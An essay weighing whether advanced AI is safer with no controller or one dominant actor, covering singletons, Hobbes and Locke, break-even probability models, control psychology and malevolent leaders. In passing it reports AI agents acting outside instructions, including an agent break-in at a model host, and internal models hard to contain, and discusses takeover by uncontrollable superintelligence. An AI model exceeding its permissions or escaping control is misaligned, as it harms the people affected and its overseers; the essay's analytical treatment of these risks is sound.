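# Whether AI is safer with no one in control or with one competent actor in control

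## What it means for no one, or for one actor, to control AI

A few companies and two governments make most of the decisions that shape advanced artificial intelligence, and none of them can bind all the others. People who worry about AI disagree over how bad this is. Some find it reassuring because a group able to control all AI development might have bad aims, and a capable group with bad aims would be worse than no one being in control. Others answer that this situation will not last, because it gives power to whoever moves fastest, and that one competent controller would be safer. The disagreement is hard to settle partly because both sides use "control" and "safer" loosely.

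### Three claims in one phrase

"No one is in control of AI" can mean that nobody steers it, that nobody could stop it, or that AI systems obey nobody. Any of these can be true while the others are false.

The claim that no one steers AI means that no person or group decides which systems get built, in what order and for what purpose. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two "barely controlled" races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers, limited only by money and physical constraints. In *Lack of AI governance is a real threat*, the political scientist Ian Bremmer (2026) likewise complains that almost nobody is governing AI, because politicians lack the expertise and companies will not regulate themselves.

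A government that has never steered AI development may still be able to stop it. The US government showed how much of this power it has in June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and the company had to disable both models for every customer. Anthropic could not reliably tell foreigners from other users in real time, as Hindustan Times explained in *Why the US restricted & then restored Anthropic's most powerful AI models*. The Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June but reserved the right to bring it back.

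So one state can take one company's product off the market in an afternoon, but that is far less than the power to halt AI. The order restricted access to two finished models, not the training of new ones, and it did not apply to developers in China. No such order could recall an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A worldwide halt would need an agreement between states, and the Council on Foreign Relations notes in *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control* that no concrete international agreements exist.

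As for obedience, Axios's *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) lists several episodes in which AI systems acted outside their instructions, including a break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Such episodes are far from a situation in which AI systems obey no one. The debate over whether no one or one actor should control AI is mainly about steering and stopping it, but obedience limits both, because an actor whose AI systems ignore orders has less control than it thinks.

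Researchers call an AI system aligned when it pursues the aims that people meant it to have. This definition doesn't specify which people. A system aligned with its operator does what the operator wants, which is bad for everyone else if the operator is a tyrant. A system aligned with humanity's interests would refuse some of the tyrant's orders.

### Dominant actors and singletons

In this debate, a world is uncoordinated when several actors develop powerful AI and no person, state or agreement can make them all stop or follow rules. A dominant actor is one person, group, company, state or AI system able to impose its decisions about AI on everyone else. A treaty that bound every developer would fall between the two, because it would coordinate them without putting one actor in control. Writers also use "unipolar" for a world shaped by one leading power and "multipolar" for a world in which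 several powers must take each other into account.

An actor could become dominant by gaining a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough to overpower all rivals. The most commonly proposed source of such a lead is superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every task that matters for power. A company that could overpower its rivals has this advantage even if it chooses not to use it, and its rivals then depend on its restraint.

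The most general term is "singleton", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defines in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Bostrom's singleton can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. No present state qualifies, because even a nuclear-armed government that taxes and governs its own territory cannot rule out destruction by another nuclear power.

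Bostrom's examples of a singleton include a democratic world republic and a friendly superintelligent machine as well as a world dictatorship. A singleton may contain many different people and groups pursuing different goals, as a liberal democracy does, and its inhabitants or their representatives may set its policy. A machine singleton might enforce only a few background conditions, such as security, and otherwise go almost unnoticed. Bostrom would also count a world without a ruler as a singleton if all advanced cultures came to hold the same basic values, or if a moral code spread because its followers favoured one another and could detect cheats. The category is so broad that anyone who argues for or against singletons in general leaves out most of what matters.

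An actor could dominate AI without being a singleton that controls everything else as well. For example, a state might be able to shut down any data centre on Earth but leave other governments in charge of their own taxes, borders and courts. It might later take control of those too.

According to Bostrom, all singletons can solve global coordination problems, in which parties acting separately produce a result that all of them would rather avoid. Bostrom's examples include arms races, a race to colonise space that burns up the resources there, and evolutionary pressures that push a population towards something dreadful. Bostrom also lists the risk that a single state or clique might gain a decisive technological lead and use it to harm or rob the rest. This example is awkward because, as Bostrom concedes, the clique could itself become a singleton. He replies that a singleton set up beforehand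 might have shared the benefits more fairly.

Bostrom weighs these advantages against the danger that the singleton turns out bad, in which case "all the eggs are in one basket". When one state among many goes bad, several things limit the damage. Competitors overtake its ruined economy, neighbours may intervene, some of its people leave, science arrives from abroad, and better-run countries give reformers examples to cite. None of this would work under a bad singleton. A good singleton might maintain a variety of societies within itself as insurance.

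Bostrom thinks a singleton could also last for ever if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it prevent every internal challenge. That would be a case of lock-in, a state of affairs, good or bad, that later generations can no longer change. He also judged it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton of some kind. This opinion rests partly on the long historical trend from bands to chiefdoms to nation states. If it is right, an uncoordinated world is temporary, and anyone who favours one has to consider what it will turn into.

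### Which ruler?

The danger depends on whether anyone controls AI, whether that controller is competent, and whether its aims are good. Competence covers two skills, keeping power and handling AI, and a controller may have one without the other. Three imaginary rulers, each with sole authority over advanced AI, show how much the dangers differ.

A dictator might want a military AI ready for a national holiday and jail the engineers who report that it ignored commands in testing. The main danger then is an accident that nobody dared to prevent. Deliberate oppression is less of a worry than it seems, because a ruler this careless may not keep power for long or get much use out of the AI. That reassurance doesn't hold if the dictator handles AI badly but is very good at staying in power.

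A second dictator listens to the engineers and tests the system until it obeys reliably. The dictator then uses it to read every private message and to replace the soldiers who might have refused to fire on a crowd. The risk of an accident is low, but the system is dangerous when it works as intended, because the people who might once have removed the dictator no longer can.

Now suppose a competent ruler who means well. This ruler avoids the accident and does not oppress anyone, but builds the best moral opinions of the day permanently into the AI systems that run the world. A sincere reformer who had done this in a century that accepted slavery might have made slavery permanent. The apparatus of control would also outlive the ruler, and a successor could be anybody. (A well-meaning but incompetent ruler brings back the danger of accidents, good intentions notwithstanding.)

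It helps to reserve "malevolent" for an actor who wants others to suffer or does not care whether they do. Someone who causes suffering by mistake is different, because evidence might change their mind.

People who are reassured by the idea of no one controlling AI tend to compare that with control by a competent tyrant, while people who want someone in charge tend to compare it with control by a competent and benign ruler. Each comparison favours the side that makes it, and neither is much use without some estimate of which ruler the world would get.

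### What "safer" can measure

A person might want to be safe from at least four things. The most obvious is extinction. The second is permanent tyranny, an oppressive order that has become locked in. The third is extreme suffering, more intense or on a larger scale than any in history, which a tyranny may or may not involve. The fourth and broadest is the loss of a good long-run future. This includes extinction and permanent tyranny, but also less dramatic failures, such as a civilisation that survives but squanders its resources in Bostrom's race for space.

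The ranking of disorder and rule can change with the measure. The figures below are invented, and serve only to show how.

| Chance of | Uncoordinated world | One competent ruler of unknown character |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 20% | 5% |
| Permanent tyranny | 5% | 30% |
| Extreme suffering (within the tyranny figure) | 1% | 3% |
| Losing a good long-run future, by any route | 45% | 40% |

The bottom row is the sum of the chances of extinction, tyranny and squandering the future in some other way. That last chance is 20% without a ruler and 5% with one. On these numbers, the ruler is safer if we measure by extinction or the long-run future, and the uncoordinated world is safer if we measure by tyranny or suffering, so two people could accept every figure and still disagree about which is safer.

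How far they disagree depends on how bad they think permanent tyranny is compared with extinction. If we ignore the quieter failures and count extinction as a loss of 1 and permanent tyranny as a loss of *w*, the expected loss is 0.20 + 0.05*w* in the uncoordinated world and 0.05 + 0.30*w* under the ruler. These are equal when *w* is 0.6, so anyone who thinks permanent tyranny is more than 60% as bad as extinction should prefer the uncoordinated world, and anyone who thinks it is less bad than that should prefer the ruler. Other probabilities would move the threshold or remove it.

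The time horizon also matters. Someone who looks only twenty years ahead counts only the first twenty years of a permanent tyranny and misses most of the harm from lock-in, which makes *w* small and the ruler attractive.

### Who holds power over AI in December 2026

By these definitions, the present world is uncoordinated, although power is concentrated among a few actors. Much of that power comes from compute, the processing capacity of specialised chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

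Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five top AI developers were using in December 2025, measured as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips. The median estimates are about 1.7 million for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's laboratory and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. The uncertainty is wide enough that either OpenAI or Google DeepMind may have led. No developer had as much as a third of the five-company total. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use, and SpaceX has begun renting capacity to its competitors Anthropic and Google. A developer that relies on rented hardware can hardly dominate anyone without its suppliers' consent.

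The United States and China are the only states that matter much at the frontier of AI. They account for nearly all the estimated compute used to train frontier models, according to a chart by Dror Poleg in *Old/New* based on Epoch AI's database of notable models. The United States has far more resources. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China's Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute in 2026 as America's Nvidia, and China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Yet Chinese companies are only a few months behind American ones, according to Seth Center, who led the American delegation at the two countries' 2024 talks on AI (*How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit*, interview published by WVIA, 2026). The talks achieved little. Center blames the Chinese side for seeking advantage,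 though this is only one party's account, and he also says more Chinese researchers now take the risks seriously.

The US government has real but mostly informal power over American AI companies. Apart from the June order, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of its GPT-5.6 Sol model, and OpenAI did so, as AP reported in *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). An executive order created a framework for vetting the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, but described participation as voluntary.

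Outsiders cannot see everything AI companies have built. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Madison Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who said both companies have internal models that are far more powerful than their public ones and have been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. The sources are anonymous, but public evidence supports their claim about the models' power, since an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. Staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

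Axios's *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic staff were already making heavy use of an unreleased model for coding, agentic work and generating data. The company called such exploratory models a standard part of its research. If developers keep their strongest systems internal, they gain a private advantage, and a government that vets models just before release will not have checked them before they are put to use. Rankings based on public models may also fail to show that one developer is well ahead.

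The American commentator Ben Rhodes (2026), in *Is Anyone in Control of AI?*, calls it a myth that no one can change this situation. Rhodes describes a circle of excuses in which company leaders insist that only the government can slow them down, the government leaves the pace to the market, and investors trust that things will somehow work out. Industry and government both add that they could not stop because of the race with China. Rhodes replies that people have been proposing workable rules for years, such as safety testing before release and compulsory incident reports, and that the companies could agree among themselves to pause or slow down markedly if the government will not act.

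The argument that not controlling AI differs from being unable to control it is persuasive for the United States. A government that can switch off two leading models in an afternoon has some power over the companies on its soil. The argument is weaker for China, which American decisions do not bind. Rhodes answers that the United States cannot simply "beat" a country that already has advanced AI. This is a fair objection to racing, but it does not show that Beijing would join a slowdown.

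## Why having no one in control can look safer than a malevolent ruler

For Rhodes, the lack of control over AI is a failure that governments and companies could correct. The people who find it reassuring reason roughly like this:

1. Competence multiplies the effect of an actor's aims, so a capable ruler does more good or more harm than an incapable one.
2. Nobody knows in advance what aims the actor who gains control of AI will have, and they could be malevolent.
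3. Control by a competent, malevolent ruler is worse than disorder.
4. Therefore, as long as no competent actor is in control, the world avoids the worst case.

### What the premises support

The first premise holds best for things people do on purpose. A cruel person with no power can torment a family, but the same person at the head of an efficient secret police can torment a country. Incompetence offers some protection from people with bad aims, but it also makes accidents more likely.

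People who find disorder reassuring tend to overlook that competence also helps a ruler achieve good aims. A capable and decent ruler could restrain a reckless developer and share out the benefits of AI, so a world without a competent controller avoids the worst case but also misses the best.

Few people would dispute the second premise, which is only that nobody can rule out a bad ruler, however likely or unlikely one is.

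The third premise is harder to assess because disorder can mean anything from an uneasy peace between AI powers to extinction. Anyone who thinks extinction is worse than any tyranny cannot accept that malevolent rule is worse than every form of disorder. The premise is more plausible if it means that malevolent rule is worse than disorder on average.

The conclusion holds only as long as the disorder lasts. If disorder lets whoever moves fastest take power, it may only postpone the worst case.

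Even if we grant all of this, the argument shows only that having no ruler is better than having the worst ruler. It doesn't follow that having no ruler is better than having a ruler, though the two claims are easy to confuse. Similarly, walking home is safer than riding with a drunk driver, but that is no reason to refuse a lift from a sober one.

The better way to complete the argument is to add a fifth premise, that the chance of a good ruler is too low to justify the risk of a bad one. The alternative is to judge each option by its worst possible outcome. This rule seems to favour disorder only if we overlook the worst outcomes of disorder, which include extinction and a malevolent ruler who emerges from the chaos. The rule also ignores probability, so it would reject a ruler with a one-in-a-million chance of turning out badly.

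### The break-even probability

How low is too low depends on what is at stake. Let *G* be the value of a world under a good ruler, *B* the value of a world under a bad ruler, and *N* the average value of a world with no ruler. Let *p* be the chance that the ruler turns out to be good. One-actor control then has an expected value of *pG* + (1 − *p*)*B*, and it is better than having no ruler when

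*pG* + (1 − *p*)*B* > *N*.

Subtracting *B* from both sides gives *p*(*G* − *B*) > *N* − *B*. Since a good ruler is better than a bad one, *G* − *B* is positive and we can divide by it:

*p* > (*N* − *B*) / (*G* − *B*).

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. Suppose that a good ruler is worth 100, no ruler is worth 60 and extinction is worth 0. If a bad ruler is as bad as extinction, *B* is 0 and the break-even probability is 60/100 = 0.6. If a bad ruler is as far below extinction as a good ruler is above it, *B* is −100 and the break-even probability rises to 160/200 = 0.8.

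These figures are invented, and other figures give very different answers:

| Good ruler (*G*) | No ruler (*N*) | Bad ruler (*B*) | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 60 | −100 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 60 | −1,000 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 20 | −100 | 0.60 |
| 100 | −50 | −100 | 0.25 |

The first three rows show why the possibility of extreme suffering matters. The worse a bad ruler could be, the more certain we must be that the ruler is good before accepting one. The last two rows show that someone who expects disorder to go very badly should accept a ruler even if that ruler is more likely to be bad than good.

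The formula also has limits. If *N* is higher than *G*, no probability is high enough, and if *B* is higher than *N*, even a bad ruler is better than none. The formula also treats every ruler as either good or bad, but real rulers can fall in between. Suppose a ruler has a 50% chance of being good, a 40% chance of being mediocre, with a value of 50, and a 10% chance of being bad, with a value of −100. The expected value is 50 + 20 − 10 = 60, the same value we gave to having no ruler. The two options are equal even though the chance of a good ruler is well below 0.8, because most of the rulers who aren't good are mediocre rather than bad.

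### Polecats, foxes and lions

Philosophers have long argued about the values of *N* and *B*. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes made the classic case for accepting a ruler, arguing that life without one was a state of war. He thought people would break their agreements when it suited them unless they feared punishment: "covenants, without the sword, are but words". So everyone relies on their own strength and treats everyone else as a threat. Small alliances don't help much, because attackers need only a slight advantage in strength to defeat them, which tempts others to attack. An alliance against a common enemy falls apart once the enemy has gone. Hobbes's remedy was for everyone to hand all their power to one man, or one assembly, able to force them to keep the peace.

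Hobbes also refused to attach conditions to the sovereign's power. His sovereign makes no agreement with the subjects and so cannot break one, and the subjects may not justly depose or punish the sovereign. He argued that if subjects could accuse the sovereign of breaking the terms, someone would have to judge the dispute, and with no judge above both sides they would end up fighting again. Anyone who wants a single controller of AI to obey limits faces the same problem, because somebody has to enforce the limits and the controller can by definition impose its decisions about AI on everyone else.

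John Locke, writing about four decades later, attacked the defenders of absolute monarchy on this point. On their account, he said, people escaped a lawless condition by agreeing that everyone except one man should live under laws. That man would keep all the freedom of the lawless condition, with far more power and no fear of punishment. Locke wrote that believing this means thinking people are so foolish that they guard against polecats and foxes but feel safe being devoured by lions. He also argued that a man who would have been insolent and harmful in the woods would probably be no better as a king.

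Locke's lions combine the first and third premises. An absolute ruler has the same faults as other people and much more power to act on them. But Locke still wanted a government, one whose lawmakers must obey their own laws, with different people making the laws and carrying them out, and a people who can remove it if it betrays them. He also thought that the inconveniences of living without government soon drive people to form one. His argument against a ruler from whom nobody can appeal therefore doesn't support the idea that nobody should rule.

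Locke also suggested that early peoples often trusted one good man with power, without setting limits on it, and later suffered under successors who were not good. If so, *p* should be the chance that every ruler in the line is good. If each ruler has an independent 90% chance of being good, the chance that five in a row are good is about 59%, just below the break-even probability of 0.6 in the first example.

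The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam applies the case against absolute power to AI by contrasting two visions of a safe future. In the first, the most trustworthy people happen to get there first, and the single, immensely powerful AI they build is designed well enough to keep the world safe. In the second, almost everyone has access to powerful AI systems, and the world is safe because it is resilient, with billions of people able to check one another. Naam accepts that the second world would have accidents, malicious uses and unintended side effects. He prefers it because pluralistic societies have lasted better and done more for their people, while concentrated power caused some of the worst catastrophes of the past century.

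Naam puts the burden of proof on those who favour a singleton. They say that AI is too dangerous for a plural world, and he wants extremely strong evidence for this, beyond thought experiments about runaway AI. This is a reasonable demand of anyone who asks for absolute power, but it is less decisive than it looks, because a world in which almost everyone has a superintelligence has no precedent either. The plural societies Naam admires also had governments, which stopped citizens from building private armies. Their success is good evidence that limited power is better than absolute power, as Locke believed, but much weaker evidence about a world in which nobody can restrain anyone else.

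The complaint that the fear rests only on thought experiments is also weaker now, because companies have reported real cases of AI systems acting outside their instructions. None of these cases came close to a catastrophe, so the evidence is still far from what Naam asks for.

### When a villain's control would be good news

Everything so far assumes that whoever has the AI can use it. Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, challenged this assumption in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). OpenAI had just announced its founding, with Elon Musk and Sam Altman as co-chairs, and both argued that many widely available AIs would be safer than one. When an interviewer asked whether this would empower a "Dr. Evil", Altman replied that most humans are good and that many AIs would probably work to stop the occasional bad actor, whereas nothing could counteract a single AI in Dr. Evil's hands.

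Alexander answered that if Dr. Evil turned out to be using a superintelligent AI, we should "cry tears of joy and declare victory", because anyone having usable control over the first superintelligence would be more than we have a right to expect. He worried instead about a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI until confident it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral skips the testing and so wins any fair race. If Dr. Good publishes the work so that no one can monopolise it, Dr. Amoral downloads it and runs it without testing it.

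Alexander illustrated the danger with a fable. In the 1920s, some elites fear that one country will monopolise uranium and rule the world with atomic bombs. They invent a bomb that anyone can build from car parts without uranium, though a small error in building it will blow up a hemisphere. They post the instructions to every household. This prevents an atomic tyranny, but the bombs destroy both hemispheres within a week.

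The objection is strongest if AI goes from weak to superhuman very suddenly, which Alexander calls a hard takeoff, and if a superhuman AI is hard to control. A hard takeoff would leave little time for testing or for rivals to balance one another. Alexander accepts that if progress is slow and control is easy, we have to worry about who controls the AIs, and that OpenAI's plan makes the most sense in that case. If progress is sudden but the AI stays well behaved, Dr. Evil becomes a real worry again, though Alexander takes this as a reason not to give him the research.

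Alexander's argument puts *N* close to zero, because he thinks having no one in control means extinction by an AI that obeys nobody. If a bad ruler is no worse than extinction, the break-even probability is zero and any ruler will do. This is a strong reply to people who picture a bad ruler as a greedy billionaire or a vain president, but it fails for a ruler who wants others to suffer. If such a ruler is worth −100, the break-even probability with *N* at zero is 0.5, which is lower than 0.8 but still far from zero.

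There is a further gap in the objection. Dr. Evil is good news because he has already solved the problem of control, and putting one actor in charge doesn't solve it. A sole ruler might build an AI that obeys nobody, just as competing companies might. Suppose AI stays under human control with probability *r* if there is one ruler and *d* if there is none, and that losing control means extinction, with a value of 0. Keep the values of 100 and −100 for good and bad rulers, and let a world with no ruler be worth 60 if humans keep control of their AIs. One-actor control is then better when

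*r*(200*p* − 100) > 60*d*.

If *r* and *d* are equal, they cancel, and the break-even probability is still 0.8 however hard AI is to control. If a ruler would keep control 60% of the time and a disorderly world only 20%, the break-even probability falls to 0.6. So the difficulty of controlling AI favours a ruler only to the extent that the ruler would be more likely than a disorderly world to keep control, for example by taking the time that Dr. Good needs.

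Alexander pictured a hard takeoff as an AI that is as smart as a cow on 1 January and by 1 February has proved the Riemann hypothesis and begun building a ring around the sun. Progress since he wrote has taken years rather than weeks, and several companies' systems have improved side by side. That is gradual enough for the question of who controls AI to matter. But it doesn't rule out a sudden jump later, and control is already imperfect, so the other half of the objection keeps much of its force.

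### Feeling reassured and being safe

None of these arguments explains why the absence of a ruler should feel comforting, and that feeling is poor evidence about *p*, *N* or *B*. The main psychological theory about a related feeling, the theory of compensatory control, predicts the opposite reaction. According to this theory, people who feel that they lack control over their own lives make up for it by believing that something else is in control, such as God or the government.

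*God and the Government* (Kay, Gaucher and colleagues, 2008) tested the theory in four experiments and a comparison of 67 countries. In the first experiment, participants recalled a pleasant recent event over which they had either total control or none, then rated their belief in God. Those who recalled having no control expressed more belief, but only when the questions described God as controlling events rather than as a creator. Another experiment found a similar effect on people's defence of their social and political system. Across the 67 countries, people who felt less control over their lives supported government control more.

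The effect also seemed to work in reverse. Patheos' *Out of control* (2009) describes participants pressing a key to try to make a green circle appear on a screen, although none of them could influence it. Those who had first watched a video about the government's failure to keep order were more likely to think that they controlled the circle. People seem to need some trust in whoever is in charge to compensate for low personal control by supporting the government, since the link between the two disappeared in countries with corrupt governments.

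Some people may prefer even an enemy to having no one in control. Sullivan, Landau and Rothschild (2010) argued in *An Existential Function of Enemyship* that a powerful enemy can be less frightening than a world of random dangers. During the 2008 US presidential election, they asked one group of students to consider how much control they had over serious matters, such as catching a disease or finding a job, and another group to consider trivial matters, such as how much television they watched. The first group was more inclined to believe that their candidate's opponents were tampering with voting machines, according to Pacific Standard's *The Comforting Notion of an All-Powerful Enemy*.

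In another experiment, students read an essay describing the government as either competent or overwhelmed by recession and crime. Those who read that it was overwhelmed blamed a personal enemy for more of the bad events in a list. When the social system seemed orderly, people whose sense of control was under threat tended to put more faith in the government instead. In the last experiment, thinking about an enemy whose power was unclear made such people see less risk in the world and feel more in control of their lives.

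If these findings are right, anxiety about AI should make people too ready to believe that somebody is in charge, whether a wise government or a sinister company. People who take comfort in the absence of a ruler would be resisting this tendency, which is to their credit, but they could still be wrong about how great the danger is.

However, the findings have not held up well. The original experiment on belief in God had only nine people in each group. In *Compensatory control and religious beliefs* (2019), Hoogeveen, Wagenmakers and colleagues, including Kay himself, repeated it with 829 people in the Netherlands and the United States. Recalling a lack of control did not increase belief in a controlling God in either country. The Dutch data were about 5 times as likely if the task had no effect as if it had the predicted effect, and the American data about 11 times as likely. Americans who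 generally felt less control over their lives did believe more strongly in a controlling God, but we can't tell from this correlation which causes which.

Attempts to show that a loss of control makes people believe in hidden enemies have fared no better. Stojanov, Bering and Halberstadt (2020), in *Does Perceived Lack of Control Lead to Conspiracy Theory Beliefs?*, ran six online studies and found no such effect, although people who felt less in control tended to believe more in conspiracies. They point out that belief in malevolent plotters is an odd source of comfort when more benign sources are available. Stojanov and Halberstadt's (2020) meta-analysis, *Does lack of control lead to conspiracy beliefs?*, found a negligible overall effect of −0.05 standard deviations.

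The memory task that many of these experiments use may be part of the trouble. Bukowski, Potoczek and colleagues (2024), in *What do we manipulate when reminding people of (not) having control?*, examined the memories that participants wrote down. Memories of having control also differed from memories of lacking it in other ways, such as how emotional they were, so the task may change much more than a person's sense of control.

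Some results show the opposite. In four of the five experiments in *Political change as group-based control*, people whose sense of control was threatened during an economic or political crisis became less willing to support the traditional parties. The exception came from Spain during a political deadlock, when people who felt that neither they nor their group could change anything supported the traditional party most. If the same pattern holds for AI, frightened people will turn against those in charge if they think change is possible and support them if they don't.

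## Who would end up in control, and what power would do to them

The break-even probability is of little use without some idea of *p*, the chance that whoever gains control of AI turns out to be good. That chance depends on who tends to win power and how power then changes them. These two factors may have opposite effects, since a ruler who won a vicious contest could mellow once the rivals were gone, and one chosen in a fair election could get worse every year.

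### Who wins

Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, argue that malevolent people often rise to power and may be over-represented among leaders. They describe malevolence by four traits that psychologists call the Dark Tetrad. Machiavellianism is a readiness to manipulate and deceive people for personal gain, and narcissism is an inflated sense of self-importance. Psychopathy is a callous lack of empathy and guilt, often combined with recklessness, and sadism is pleasure in other people's pain. The traits tend to occur together, and people have them to different degrees. Althaus and Baumann are worried only about people who have them to an extreme degree.

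Much of the essay's evidence is historical. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims, Mao enjoyed watching torture, and Hitler had the men who plotted to kill him in 1944 hanged with piano wire, and had the hangings filmed. It also covers Saddam Hussein, Pol Pot and several other dictators, and cites studies of business, military and political leaders. The essay suggests that people with dark traits want power more than others do, and that their lack of scruples helps them get it. This advantage should be greatest where there is no rule of law, because someone who hesitates to murder or betray will usually lose to someone who doesn't.

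A list of monstrous dictators doesn't show how common such people are among dictators. Althaus and Baumann themselves name several people who rose within autocratic systems and treated their subjects comparatively well, including Lee Kuan Yew, Mikhail Gorbachev and Marcus Aurelius. They also admit that historians may look harder for signs of cruelty in leaders who did great harm, which would make the link between character and atrocity seem stronger than it is.

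Studies of ordinary workplaces find a much smaller advantage, or none. *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Credé, 2019) combined 92 samples and found that people with psychopathic traits were only slightly more likely to become leaders. In a summary of the work, Landay and Harms think the average chief executive is unlikely to be a psychopath, but they conclude that organisations fail to screen such people out, at least among male candidates. A similar review, *Narcissism and Leadership*, found that narcissists are more likely to become leaders but are no better at leading. Their extraversion seems to explain why they become leaders more often.

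Anderson, Sharps and Soto (2020), in *People with disagreeable personalities (selfish, combative, and manipulative)*, provide better evidence because they followed people over time. They measured how disagreeable participants were before starting their careers, then how much power they had at work about 14 years later. The selfish and manipulative participants had no advantage. Their aggression helped them, but their lack of generosity towards colleagues cancelled out the benefit (Medical Xpress, 2020). Anderson warned that the findings don't apply directly to electoral politics, though he thought politicians need allies too.

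These results are reassuring if the contest for control of AI resembles an office career, but much less so if it resembles a coup. Even a small advantage can compound if people must win many contests to reach the top. Suppose that 1% of candidates are dangerous and that they are 1.5 times as likely as the others to win each of five promotions. The odds that a winner is dangerous then grow by a factor of 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, so dangerous people make up about 7% of those who reach the top. If they have no advantage, as Anderson and colleagues found for disagreeable people, the figure stays at 1%.

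The starting figure is uncertain too. *What is malevolence?*, a follow-up essay, cites a review of 16 samples that put the prevalence of psychopathy at 4.5% of adults, or 1.2% under a stricter definition that stresses criminal behaviour. Among managers, executives and some other professionals, it was 12.9%. Candidates for German state parliaments scored 0.5 to 0.7 points higher than students on a five-point scale of dark traits, although students are a poor stand-in for the general public. Nearly 17% of more than 37,000 people who answered another questionnaire agreed that they would like to make some people suffer, even if it meant going to hell with them. That result may overstate malevolence, because agreeing with a statement takes no effort and many of them may have had one particular person in mind. But the clever and ambitious people who matter most here have good reason to lie on such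 tests, so the figures could also be too low.

Recognising a malevolent candidate in time would help, but people have a poor record of doing so. Neville Chamberlain trusted Hitler. Althaus and Baumann recount that Winston Churchill acknowledged Chamberlain's mistake but did not think he himself was wrong about Stalin.

### Power in the laboratory

A decent actor who wins control of AI may not stay decent. Observing powerful people is a poor way to test whether power corrupts, because those who behave badly may have been that way before they sought power. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues avoided this problem in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015) by assigning power at random.

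Their first experiment involved 478 business students in Switzerland, of whom 162 became leaders. Each leader decided how to divide money with either one or three anonymous followers in the same room, who had no say. Leaders could keep the standard division, share more evenly, or take 50 points for themselves at a cost of 60 to the followers. Some had a fourth option, which gave them 150 points and cost the followers 180. Of the leaders with one follower and three options, 39% made a selfish choice. About 60% did so when they had either three followers or the fourth option, and 78% did so when they had both.

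In the second experiment, the students first said what a responsible leader should do, and only about 3% chose the selfish option. The 168 who became leaders each started with one follower and made fifteen decisions in three stages. The researchers gave 72 of them two more followers in the second stage and the very selfish option in the third. Among leaders who had not endorsed selfish behaviour beforehand, 47% of those whose power stayed low never behaved selfishly in the last two stages, compared with 19% of those who gained power. People who scored high on honesty started out less selfish, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of more power. The effect was greatest in people with high testosterone.

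Some of this may have little to do with power. The researchers kept the followers' total loss constant, so a leader with three followers took 20 points from each instead of 60 from one, which may have felt less cruel. The extra option also paid three times as much, which made it more tempting.

Another experiment suggests how power might change people. Researchers told 206 participants that they had the best score on a leadership test, but made only half of them "boss" of a group task. The University of Melbourne's *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism* concludes from this experiment that power makes people more narcissistic, which leads them to misuse it. Mead (2018) had expected a growing sense of entitlement to cause most of the harm, because it is the part of narcissism most closely linked to harmful behaviour.

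The dictator game, as economists call this kind of experiment, is very different from ruling with a superintelligence. Students stand to gain only a few dollars, and they hold power for about an hour, with no time to reflect on how it has changed them. In one respect, however, the leaders were closer to absolute power than any real ruler has been, because they were anonymous and their followers could not protest, retaliate or remove them. These leaders had nothing to fear and still behaved worse as their power grew, so fear of losing power cannot be the only thing that corrupts. They did have money to gain, though, whereas a ruler who already has everything might have nothing to gain.

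### The case that secure power improves people

*Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (Herd, 2026), a post on the AI risk forum LessWrong, argues that power "probably purifies" a ruler who has an obedient artificial superintelligence (ASI) and no rivals. Herd accepts that power has usually gone together with cruelty, but he blames the competition that surrounds power. Every ruler so far has been mortal and surrounded by rivals, and many risked death and torture for themselves and their families if they lost. A ruler with an obedient ASI and no rivals would be the first in history to be safe.

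Herd claims that most people are basically good, meaning only that they wish others well more than ill. He then argues that past atrocities mostly served some practical purpose. Leopold II of Belgium brutalised the Congo for rubber, and the United States wiped out Native Americans to take their land. The Russian nobles who exploited their serfs were greedy but rarely sadistic, though Herd admits that everything he knows about serfdom came from two AI models. He attributes many of the other deaths under dictatorships to ignorance. For example, a Soviet regional party chief promised Khrushchev that he would triple meat production, and slaughtered so many animals that he crippled production for years.

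A superintelligence would remove these causes, because the ruler would not need anyone's labour or land and could make every subject richer than a king with a single order. Even a slight concern for other people would then be enough for the ruler to do so, since it would require almost no sacrifice.

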